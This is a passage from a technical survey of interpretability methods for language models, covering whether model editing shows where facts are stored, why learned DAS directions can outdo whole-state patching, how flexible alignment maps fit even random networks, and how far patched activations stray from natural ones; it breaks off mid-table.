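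Going from an edit to a patch is only approximate. An ordinary patch uses a v of length 1, which in practice limits its effect too much to match a ROME edit. Makelov and colleagues therefore allowed v to have any length and used a source activation of zero, so that x becomes x − (vᵀx)v. The best match to a given edit has the form

v = αW⁺a + u

Here W⁺a is a hidden activation that W maps to a, α is a constant, and u lies in the null space of W. The term αW⁺a makes the layer write in the same direction as the edit. The term u can't affect the output by itself, so it can be fitted to make vᵀx vary across inputs as the edit's bᵀx does, but with the opposite sign. In layers 20 to 35, the resulting interventions closely matched ROME in how much they raised the new answer's probability and how much they changed the layer's outputs overall. Without u, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

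That collapse shows how much the matched intervention depends on the null space, but the dependence comes partly from the fit, because u is the only part free to match b. ROME's formula is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't imply the fact was stored at that location, since it gives W′k = t for any matrix W, even a random one. The edit then needs a key that distinguishes the subject and later layers that produce "Paris" when they receive t, but W need not have stored anything about the Space Needle.

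A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can be made to carry a fact, not that it did so before. The method creates the link between the subject and the new answer, while the later layers that turn t into "Paris" were already part of the trained model. Makelov and colleagues don't call this spurious, because an edit is supposed to change the model, but its success is not evidence of where the fact was stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) extends the point from facts to truthfulness, using a search for the best edit to each of 24 randomly chosen attention heads. For five of the heads, editing that head alone gave essentially optimal control, although a classifier could not read truthfulness from any of the five with high accuracy.

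### Choosing a layer in 2026

Later work has mostly upheld the finding of Hase and colleagues, with some variation between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, and 0.33 in another, Dream. Like the comparison by Meng and colleagues, these correlations are between profiles across layers, so even 0.98 doesn't show that tracing could be used to choose the right layer for a particular fact.

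Tracing can also identify different layers for the same fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three prompts linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris led to layers 16, 12 and 20. The layer with the largest effect can also be a bad place to edit. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports that in two Llama models, the effects at the subject's last token peaked in early layers, but editing those layers considerably damaged the models' general abilities. It therefore edits middle layers instead.

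Researchers still use tracing to choose layers, as in *Moir* (2026), which selects a range of neighbouring layers separately for each model. This may be reasonable for finding a region that works on average. But in models that run the same layers repeatedly, tracing can't guide an edit to a particular step. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) points out that tracing may single out one pass through a layer, but every pass uses the same weights.

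### Whether location makes an edit last

Location may still matter for edits that have to survive rewording or further training. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, and found that edits guided by it often did no better than updating the whole model. They blame the way tracing localizes facts, by measuring effects on the output, which they suspect favours components that extract an answer over those that look it up.

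To find the lookup layers for facts about athletes, they trained classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at every layer, and chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers to assign some athletes a different sport, and compared the result with fine-tuning the same number of parameters chosen by other methods. On multiple-choice questions, which were not in the editing data, the lookup edits beat the others by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new answer.

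They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information came back after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. This is good evidence that where an edit is made can affect how well it lasts, but it comes from only one task. On CounterFact, retraining recovered almost nothing whichever components they had edited, so it couldn't distinguish between the methods.

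Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, which makes all such comparisons hard to interpret. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing the location in advance. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, split the people into six groups, and let each group's data update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied three existing methods for removing knowledge and measured how well the weight changes picked out the weights assigned to that knowledge, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

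For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the best existing method, scored 0.515, while a method given the true location scored 0.915. SimNPO still suppressed the addresses almost as well. But when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details and prompted them again, the method given the location left the fewest addresses recoverable. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted this attack equally well.

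These results concern deletion, and the planted details occupy random weights across most of the network, which may not be true of real facts. Boglioni and colleagues caution that storage in ordinary models may not be very local. Factors other than location also matter. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and removal methods fixed and varied only the model. Models that kept different pieces of knowledge more separate lost less of what they were meant to retain.

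There is still no good evidence that tracing an individual fact helps an editor choose which layer to change when inserting a fact. Knowing the true location can help when deleting one, but the existing methods tested in *LACUNA* did little better than chance at finding it.

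## Learned directions that outdo copying the whole state

In GPT-2's name task, copying along either learned direction did more than copying the whole activation, and published benchmarks contain many similar results. This may be surprising, because the whole activation holds everything that later layers can read from a site. Tanyel and Ayvaz worked out when copying a part can do more than copying the whole, and then measured how much of the difference comes from the loss used to train the direction.

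### Scores above the whole state's

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) uses 29 grammar tasks and the Pythia family of open models to compare seven methods for finding a direction. In one task, "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown" should be followed by "any", while the same sentence beginning with "The" should be followed by "some". The score is the logarithm of the factor by which patching along a method's direction multiplies the odds of the source's answer over the base's, so 0 means no effect. The overall score takes the best position's score in each layer and averages these over layers.

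DAS scored highest at every model size. In Pythia-1b it scored 10.74 on average. A linear probe, a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of prompt apart by their activations, scored 3.66, and the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt scored 3.17.

The appendix also lists scores for whole-state patching, which Arora and colleagues describe as much more expressive than any of the methods they tested. DAS still scores higher. On the "any" task in Pythia-31m, whole-state patching scores 2.09, meaning it multiplies the odds by about 8, while DAS scores 5.16 and multiplies them by about 174. On the median task, DAS's score is 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on the model's size.

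In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result for a direction that separates positive from negative text. They patched it between short movie reviews of opposite sentiment in Pythia-1.4b. A score of 100% means the patch changed the answer as much as replacing the entire review did. The DAS direction scored 109.8%, and the best direction found without DAS, a difference of averages, scored 73.9%.

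Tanyel and Ayvaz show that copying part of an activation can outdo copying all of it, even when the rest doesn't interfere with the concept. DAS may therefore outdo copying the whole state for some reason other than separating the concept from contents that interfere with it.

### Why a part can outdo the whole

Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the source and base activations at a site, and let z be the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's. The gradient w gives the rate at which z rises as each number in the activation increases, measured halfway between the two activations. If z changes roughly linearly over this distance, moving the activation by any vector v changes z by wᵀv. This is a first-order approximation, and the argument then takes three steps:

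1. A direction d of length 1 splits Δ into a part along d, which is d(dᵀΔ), and a remainder r perpendicular to d.
2. The effects of the two parts add up to the effect of the whole: wᵀΔ = (wᵀd)(dᵀΔ) + wᵀr.
3. The part along d therefore exceeds the whole exactly when wᵀr is negative, which means that the remainder moves the output back towards the base's answer.

To cover many pairs of prompts at once, Tanyel and Ayvaz define a matrix

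M = sym E[wΔᵀ], where sym A = ½(A + Aᵀ)

and E is the average over pairs. Patching along d has an average effect of dᵀMd. The trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the effect of copying the whole state. The largest eigenvalue of M is the largest effect that any single direction can have. Both can be computed before training anything.

Suppose the activation has two numbers and the runs differ only in the first, so Δ = (1, 0). The output depends equally on both numbers, so w = (1, 1). M has the rows (1, ½) and (½, 0), a trace of 1, and eigenvalues of 1.207 and −0.207. Copying the whole state has an effect of 1, but copying only along the best direction, which lies halfway between w and Δ, has an effect of 1.207.

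Patching along that direction moves the activation by about (0.854, 0.354). The remainder is (0.146, −0.354), with an effect of −0.207. The two runs don't differ in the second number, so the remainder's −0.354 only cancels the 0.354 that the patch added. The negative effect therefore doesn't show that the rest of the activation holds something that opposes the variable. If the first number is the variable we care about, the direction that isolates it is (1, 0), which has an effect of exactly 1, so the patched direction has a larger effect but matches the variable less well.

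Now let w = (0, 1), so the output depends only on the second number. Copying the whole state has no effect, while the direction halfway between w and Δ has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues use this construction, in which the first number is causally disconnected and the second is dormant. Their illusion and the milder excess in the first example come from the same geometry, with different angles between w and Δ.

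In a task with only two possible answers, the output depends on almost the same direction of the final activation for every pair. The angle θ between that direction and the average change Δ then fixes how far the best direction can go:

effect of the best direction ÷ effect of the whole state = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio of the best direction's effect to the whole state's effect depends on the angle between the average change and the direction the output depends on. It is 1 at 0°, 1.207 at 45° and 1.5 at 60°. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7°, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. The angle is large because most of what differs between two prompts doesn't affect the two logits in question. Patching along either direction alone has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state, and only a mixture of the two has a larger one.

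### What the loss rewards

Whether a search finds such a mixture depends on its loss. CausalGym trains DAS with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the source's answer. If the model gives that answer a probability of 60% on the source prompt, copying the whole final activation also gives 60%, but a patch that raises the probability to 99% has a lower loss. Tigges and colleagues trained their direction to maximize a difference in logits, which has no upper limit. Probes and differences of averages are fitted to the activations alone, so nothing in their training rewards a larger effect.

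Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by changing the loss while keeping the starting directions and training pairs the same. They used 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first intervened at the readout, the last layer's output at the last token. Everything that affects the answer must pass through it, so copying the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. They call this the total effect, T.

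When trained with cross-entropy, DAS had a median effect between 1.64 T and 3.00 T, depending on the model. When trained with a squared error that penalized any distance from T, its effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%. In two-answer tasks, the angle predicted the largest achievable effect before any training on the task, with a median error of 2.1–5.6%, depending on the model.

A third loss came from Bao and colleagues (2026), who argue that maximizing the probability of an answer makes steering prone to overfitting. Their method, CDAS, uses the same patch as DAS but trains it to match the source run's probabilities for every possible next token, so both overshooting and undershooting raise the loss. At the readout, this loss gave median effects of 0.91–1.06 T.

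The exceptions also suggest that the loss is responsible. In 1,124 combinations of task and model, some single direction could exceed T, and training with cross-entropy found one in all but 28. In 27 of those 28, the base's answer was always "ever", which the models typically gave a probability of around 0.5%. A patch could increase z considerably by making "ever" even less likely, but that would barely reduce the cross-entropy, so DAS left most of this possible effect unused.

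Tanyel and Ayvaz considered two other explanations. One is that the prompts differ in more than the variable of interest. Some CausalGym pairs change the noun along with its number, for example from "minister" to "senators", and when the whole state is copied, the change of noun might counteract the effect of the change in number. But the median effect of DAS was about the same on pairs that changed only the number (1.20–2.14 T) as on the original pairs (1.17–2.09 T).

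The other explanation is overfitting to the training examples. The excess remained in all 13 models tested on new templates for the two-name task, and in 223 of 224 cases on new prompts about facts such as the language of a city. Testing on held-out examples rules out effects that depend on particular training examples, but not a push that works on every example. Larger changes to the test sentences made more difference, and the median effect of DAS was only 0.45 T when they used a different grammatical construction.

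The excess at the readout therefore comes from the method. Only a normalization step and the conversion to logits follow, which leaves little room for a hidden pathway. But an effect close to T doesn't prove that the direction is faithful either, since optimizing toward T will produce that effect wherever possible.

### Inside the network

Most sites inside a network carry only part of the total effect, so a learned direction should be compared with whole-state patching at the same site. Tanyel and Ayvaz made this comparison in six models of up to 1 billion parameters, on 78 tasks. Each site was the last token of one part of the sentence, such as the subject, at one layer. Of the 18,221 sites that the difference between the prompts could reach, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 T.

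Whole-state patching at a single site might understate what the network does there, because some sites matter only in combination. The study therefore also measured how much each site added when patched together with one other part of the sentence, and used whichever figure was larger on the training pairs as the reference. DAS still exceeded this stronger reference at 15,998 sites.

At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in the best combination. Most of these DAS effects are small, with a median of 0.04 T and nine in ten below 0.43 T. A map of where DAS succeeds would still mark all of these sites, and a reader could easily conclude that the network uses them for the task.

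Patching along the DAS direction can move the answer much more than copying the whole state. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 T, while patching along the DAS direction there moved it by 0.86 T.

T is too high a target for a site that normally contributes only a tenth of it, so aiming at T does not solve the problem here. Interventions trained with squared error toward T exceeded whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 T, almost as much as the 0.11 T for those trained with cross-entropy. CDAS has the same problem because it is designed to reproduce the source run's final prediction from every site. Of the 4,630 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, CDAS produced an effect at 3,720, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy.

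When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead set the target of the squared error to the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, the learned effects stayed close to that target. However, this loss requires first measuring what the site contributes.

A direction can also exceed the effect of whole-state patching without being trained. Excluding the name task, the difference of averages gave 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching across sites, the average gradient gave 0.93 times, and the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times. Training matters because some losses favour such mixtures, but any method that arrives at one will produce an excess.

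### How attention carries the excess

An attention head scores each earlier position and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The activation at a site can influence later positions by providing the information that a head copies from the site and by helping determine the site's weight.

The same geometry applies to a head's attention score. If a is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation, copying the whole state changes the score by aᵀΔ to first order. A patch along d changes it by (aᵀd)(dᵀΔ), which can be large even when aᵀΔ is zero. Attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, so raising a position's score by 4.6 can raise its weight from 1% to about 50%. A learned patch can thus make a head attend to a position that would otherwise get almost no weight, and copy whatever is there.

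To measure how much of the effect takes this route, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches while holding every later attention weight at its value in the unpatched base run. Across all sites, holding the weights fixed removed 58% of the excess of DAS but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching. At the 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, it removed 75% of the effect of DAS. In the movie review, the effect of DAS at the verb fell from 0.86 T to 0.09 T, about the same as copying the whole state.

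This is good evidence for a hidden pathway. The later heads are part of the trained model, and the learned patch changes where they attend. Blocking that change removes much of the excess while leaving most of the ordinary effect. The loss still determines how strongly the patch uses the pathway.

The theory is less successful at predicting where this will happen. At 4,894 sites, at least one trained direction exceeded the largest effect that M allows, mostly because attention does not respond linearly. The gradient of the attention score predicted where attention would carry the effect no better than simpler measures, such as the size of Δ. In the review, the largest changes in attention occurred in layers after the one the formula describes.

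### The CausalGym ranking and the sentiment direction

Arora and colleagues already suspected that some of DAS's lead came from its training. As a control, they replaced the two answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", then subtracted each method's score on this control from its score on the real task. After the subtraction, DAS scored 3.34 and the probe 4.24 in Pythia-1b. They also noted that DAS finds effects in a newly initialized model.

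The control shows how easily a method can fit arbitrary answers, but it does not measure how much of the original effect the network produces at a site. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the published scores with those for whole-state patching. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other six methods scored higher in only 112 of 1,740 entries.

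Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in CausalGym's released code, which swaps the token positions of the base and source prompts. The error affects the 19 of 29 tasks where the two prompts can have different numbers of tokens. They corrected it and reran those tasks on five models. The median score of the difference-of-averages method rose from 0.58–0.78 to 0.96–0.98 times that of whole-state patching, and the probes reached 0.96–1.00 times. DAS still scored highest, at 1.9–3.7 times.

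The corrected scores for the simpler methods are arguably more informative than DAS's first place. They show that a single direction, found without using the output, can carry nearly everything the whole activation contributes to the answer. DAS's lead over these methods comes mostly from effects that the whole activation does not have.

CausalGym used DAS to trace negation through Pythia-1b on the "any" task and concluded that it moves from "No" to "that", then to the auxiliary "has", and finally to the main verb. The largest effects of whole-state patching follow the same path, so this account mostly holds. But DAS also produces effects of 1.1–1.4 T at "No" in layers 6 to 8, where whole-state patching produces at most 0.06 T. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of the DAS effect there. By these layers the network no longer relies on its state at "No" for this task, although the DAS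 map alone suggests that it does.

There is no good evidence that the sentiment direction published by Tigges and colleagues outdoes copying the whole state. Their code patches the direction at every token of a layer, where copying the whole state scores exactly 100%, so the published 109.8% is a small excess. But the test set had fewer than 30 prompts, and when Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the experiment, they obtained 114.7% with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%. Of the seven models they tried, only Pythia-410m, at 198.8%, came close to a reliable excess, and even that result depended on a statistical correction for small samples.

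Tigges and colleagues also had reason to trust their DAS direction because, in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, it had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.87 with the directions from four other methods. They took all of these to be noisy versions of one sentiment direction. They may be right, but such similarities do not rule out a large excess. At the median readout angle of 79.7°, the most effective direction has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the average change, but its effect is 3.3 times as large as that of the average change.

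### Checking a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever researchers report the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and keep the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this figure. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
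3. If whole-state patching has no positive effect, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention frozen. Once the researcher has chosen the other part of the sentence, all this takes at most five patched runs per test pair and no further training. The results for the movie review show how much the answer can vary between sites in the same prompt:

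| Site in Qwen2.5-0.5B | Whole state | DAS | Ratio | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 T | 0.31 T | 0.62 | 0.30 T |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 T | 0.53 T | 0.97 | 0.44 T |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 T | 0.86 T | 8.5 | 0.09 T |
| "I" before "cherished", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 T | – | 0.01 T |
| Readout | 1 T | 2.98 T | 2.98 | 2.98 T |

IIA hides these differences wherever whole-state patching already produces the source's answer on every pair.

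The check measures the size of an effect, so a direction can pass it without being the variable's direction. In the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, the suspicious direction and the supposedly correct one both have a ratio of 1, because each changes the output by 4, as does copying all three units. The formula for the best direction gives a change of about 8.3, so training for the largest possible effect would find a third direction and make the network output 9.3. Conversely, the GPT-2 direction that Makelov and colleagues accept on other evidence has a ratio above 1.

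Whole-state patching also measures only the net effect, so it would miss representations that cancel out, like those Makelov and colleagues considered for GPT-2's MLP layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the rest of the network receives only the net effect, so the site still contributes nothing to the answer. Their argument settles what the site contributes, but not whether the site represents the variable. They leave open whether such an effect should count as an illusion.

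The reference can also miss real contributions. It copies only the last token of each part of the sentence and combines at most two parts, so it would miss an effect that requires three. Its results depend on the prompts too, so a site where whole-state patching does nothing for short movie reviews may matter for longer ones or for an untested task.

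## Alignments found in networks that have learned nothing

DAS can only rotate an activation before swapping coordinates, so it finds variables stored along straight directions and would miss any stored along a curve. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed the restriction to rotations. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a flexible enough search can match any network to any algorithm, and in experiments they often found a match in networks with random weights.

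### What an alignment map does

An alignment map φ is an invertible function that turns a layer's activation into an equally long list of numbers, called latents. The researcher assigns some latents to the hypothesized variable, copies their values from the source to the base, and applies the inverse, φ⁻¹, to get the activation from which the network continues.

This is ordinary DAS if φ is a rotation, and the patch just swaps neurons if φ leaves the activation unchanged. Sutter and colleagues also used RevNets, neural networks designed to be exactly invertible. A RevNet with more layers can transform activation space in more complicated ways. Training works as in DAS.

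There is some reason to use non-linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way. But it says that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly.

### A map that does the computing

Suppose a network answers "true" only when both of its inputs are true. Its hidden layer copies the two inputs (1 for true, 0 for false), and the network answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.5. Someone might claim that the network first checks whether the inputs are equal, then answers "true" if they are equal and the first one is true. That program always gives the right answer, but nothing in the hidden layer checks for equality.

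The claim still passes with a map whose first latent is 1 if the inputs are equal and whose second latent is the first input.

| Hidden state | Latents | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | false |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | false |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | false |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | true |

Let the base be (1, 0) and the source (0, 0). The source's inputs are equal, so according to the program, the patch should change the answer to "true". Copying the source's first latent into the base's latents gives (1, 1), which φ⁻¹ turns into the hidden state (1, 1), and the network outputs "true". The network's output matches the program's for all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, so the IIA is 100%. But φ made the comparison, and the network only added two numbers. Looking for unnatural activations wouldn't reveal this either, because every patched state is one that some input produces.

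No linear map can do this, because it would make the change in the sum of the two hidden numbers depend linearly on the difference between source and base. For the base (1, 0), the sources (0, 0) and (1, 1) must each raise the sum by more than 0.5. Their differences from the base are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (−1, 1), the difference for the source (0, 1). That source would therefore raise the sum by more than 1 and make the network output "true", when the program predicts "false".

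### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists for every algorithm and every network that meet five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
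- The network solves the task.

They also prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second assumption, if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their tokens in practice.

For a single variable at a single layer, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. Choose φ so that every latent, taken alone, has a different value for every input. Any one latent then identifies the input.
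2. After a swap, the copied latent identifies the source and the others identify the base. Together they determine the algorithm's answer.
3. No input produces this mixture of latents, so we are free to choose what φ⁻¹ does with it. Send it to an unused activation from which the later layers give the algorithm's answer.

The mixtures are countable, while the suitable activations are uncountable, so there are always enough activations to keep φ invertible. For algorithms with more variables, the construction continues layer by layer.

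In the small network, we could give the four hidden states the latents (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Copying the first latent from (0, 0) into (1, 0) then gives (1, 3), which φ⁻¹ can send to (0.9, 0.9). The sum is 1.8, so the network outputs "true". This φ is little more than a lookup table with an entry for every pair of inputs. Unlike the previous map, it puts the network into states that no input produces.

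The proof needs the fifth assumption only for runs in which the patch leaves the activation unchanged. In those runs, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out and the network gives its ordinary answer. For nearly all other patches, it hardly matters whether the network can do the task.

The theorem doesn't prove that gradient descent will find such a map, or that the map will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting.

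### Training the map on random networks

They first tried this on Geiger and colleagues' task of judging whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, using a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, the IIA for a program that computes the two equalities separately fell substantially in the third layer, which could be read as evidence about where the network holds those variables. But with a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. In networks with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

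One program, which stores the first object itself, had an IIA near 50% with every map. When trained on only 1,000 examples, the RevNet exceeded 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it did not exceed 55% even on the training data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the RevNet probably lacked the capacity for such a complicated map.

The second task was the name task, with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesized program uses one variable to record whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second, then answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues patched half of the latents in the middle layer and trained φ on a million patches. Only the two larger models ever learn this task, but the RevNet reached a perfect IIA at all four sizes when the models had random weights. It did worse on the fully trained versions of the two smaller models, possibly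 because their activations had become harder to tell apart.

The 410-million-parameter model starts to solve the task at around training step 3,000. Sutter and colleagues fitted maps of different complexity to its checkpoints:

- An eight-layer RevNet aligned almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one before training began.
- A four-layer RevNet did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000.
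- RevNets with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on.
- A linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

In a randomly initialised Pythia, activations differ between sentences and the output changes when the activations do, but the map must compute which name the sentence repeats. As the model learns to do this itself, the map has less to compute, which would explain why simpler maps suffice later in training. I would put more weight on that trend than on any single IIA score. Sutter and colleagues also find the trend suggestive, but say they can't formally justify why it should favour linear representations. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task.

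### Keeping the map linear

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, and an experiment by Sutter and colleagues shows the benefit. The task was to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", where A, B and C each say whether two objects are equal. An equivalent program is "B and (A or C)". The researchers trained one network to follow the first program and another to follow the second, so they knew which was right for each network. In the second layer, where the training had placed the variables, linear maps gave the right program an IIA of about 100%, and the wrong one about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With RevNets, the difference almost disappeared. However, the test favours linear maps, because the training had assigned each variable a fixed group of neurons.

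Linear maps can still find effects in untrained networks. Makelov and colleagues randomized only one MLP layer, but Geiger and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both obtained above-chance results with DAS on random models. Prompts in CausalGym often differ in a single word, so even random activations differ along some direction, and some direction will shift the two answers' logits. To get an effect, DAS only has to combine these two directions, much as it does when a learned direction outperforms copying the whole state.

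In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues consider a model in which one direction separates the inputs by some feature and another direction controls an output. They prove that if the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to their spread, some invertible linear map makes the feature appear to control the output, even if the model never connects the two. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

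The most worrying example starts from a plausible hypothesis. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, so it may have a variable for carrying the one. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but a rotation followed by a general linear map on just two dimensions succeeded, including on held-out problems.

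The researchers then moved activations to points throughout those two dimensions and recorded the model's answers. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving along the other changed the answer by 10. In a genuine case, subject–verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs. Deleting the two arithmetic dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. That alone is weak evidence, since models can compensate for deletions, but the researchers could also link the carry signal to changes other than 10. The linear map had apparently connected two things that the model keeps separate.

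### Testing on new inputs

Held-out tests detect maps that have memorized their training examples. In the main version of the name task, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even the complex RevNet map failed on the randomly initialized 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the RevNet stayed perfect and the linear map still did reasonably well.

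Testing on new inputs is an effective check, but it depends on how those inputs differ from the old ones. The objects in the equality task are random vectors, so the test inputs were new there too, and random networks still exceeded 80%. The false carry variable also passed on new problems. The RevNet's perfect score on new names doesn't show that the trained model holds the variable either, because the model might only encode names consistently enough for the map to do the comparison itself.

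### Comparing with a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and recommends running the same analysis on networks with randomized weights. If the trained network beats all 20 randomized networks, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Researchers can also randomize a single block or use a partly trained checkpoint, depending on which alternative they want to rule out.

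This comparison would have exposed the problem in the name task, since the RevNet scored about the same on trained and untrained networks. It takes more compute for alignment maps than for many other methods, because each random network needs its own trained map.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls such baselines a low bar. In the "(A and B) or (B and C)" task, RevNets often scored above 80% on random networks and close to 100% on trained ones. Both programs would therefore beat the baseline, although each network was trained on only one of them. The false carry variable would probably beat it too, because a random Llama cannot add.

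### When several explanations pass

Even a search without flexible maps may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched the groups of neurons, and the ways of dividing their activations into 0s and 1s, for the intermediate steps of two candidate programs. They found 159 different mappings with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each program.

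They also searched in the other direction, starting with parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85, which had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates. In further networks, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but choosing the simplest did not reliably leave just one.

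Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same program in different neurons. Some of these cases may be real redundancy, since a network can hold a variable in two places. Two different programs that both score 100% are harder to dismiss, though a redundant network could in principle contain the steps of both. The networks are also tiny, and nobody can run such an exhaustive search on a language model.

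*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that more varied interventions might separate some of the rival programs. Others may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network's output. But a researcher who claims to have found the network's own algorithm should at least test rival programs with the same kind of map, because an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% is weak evidence for one program if an incompatible one scores just as high.

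## Measuring unnatural activations and planting hidden pathways

IIA can't show whether a patch works through the network's own computation, so an obvious second measurement is the distance between the patched activation and the activations the network produces by itself. Grant and colleagues measured this distance for several common methods and argued that some departures are harmless while others are misleading. Liu and Chen then built hidden pathways into real language models to check whether distance identifies the patches that succeed for the wrong reason.

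### How far patched activations stray

Grant and colleagues tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching uses the common recipe for steering vectors, the difference between two average activations.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. The researchers replaced activations with their rewritten versions.
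- Boundless DAS works like DAS but also learns how many directions to swap.

Each changed activation has a natural counterpart that it is meant to resemble. To compare sets of activations, the researchers used the earth mover's distance (EMD), the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to land on the points of the other. With all three methods, the changed activations were further from the natural ones than a second natural set was. This was true even of the sparse autoencoder, which is meant only to reconstruct the original activation. Some experiments intervene much more strongly, and Grant and colleagues cite one that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

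These measurements show only that departures are common. Grant and colleagues stress that a departure doesn't by itself make a method invalid or its conclusions wrong.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the computation that the researcher's claim is about. Suppose a layer adds two numbers and passes on the sum. Changing (2, 3) to (3, 2) leaves the sum at 5, so later layers receive the same value, even if no input ever produces (3, 2). The change is harmless for a claim about what the layer passes on, but not for a claim about how much the first number contributes, because that contribution rose from 2 to 3.

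A departure is pernicious if it changes the output through a hidden pathway, or prepares a change that appears only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that turns four numbers into three hidden units and adds them up:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

A positive total means class A. Each class has two natural activations, and the average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to the B activations should change their class to A.

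| Activation | Four numbers | Hidden units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
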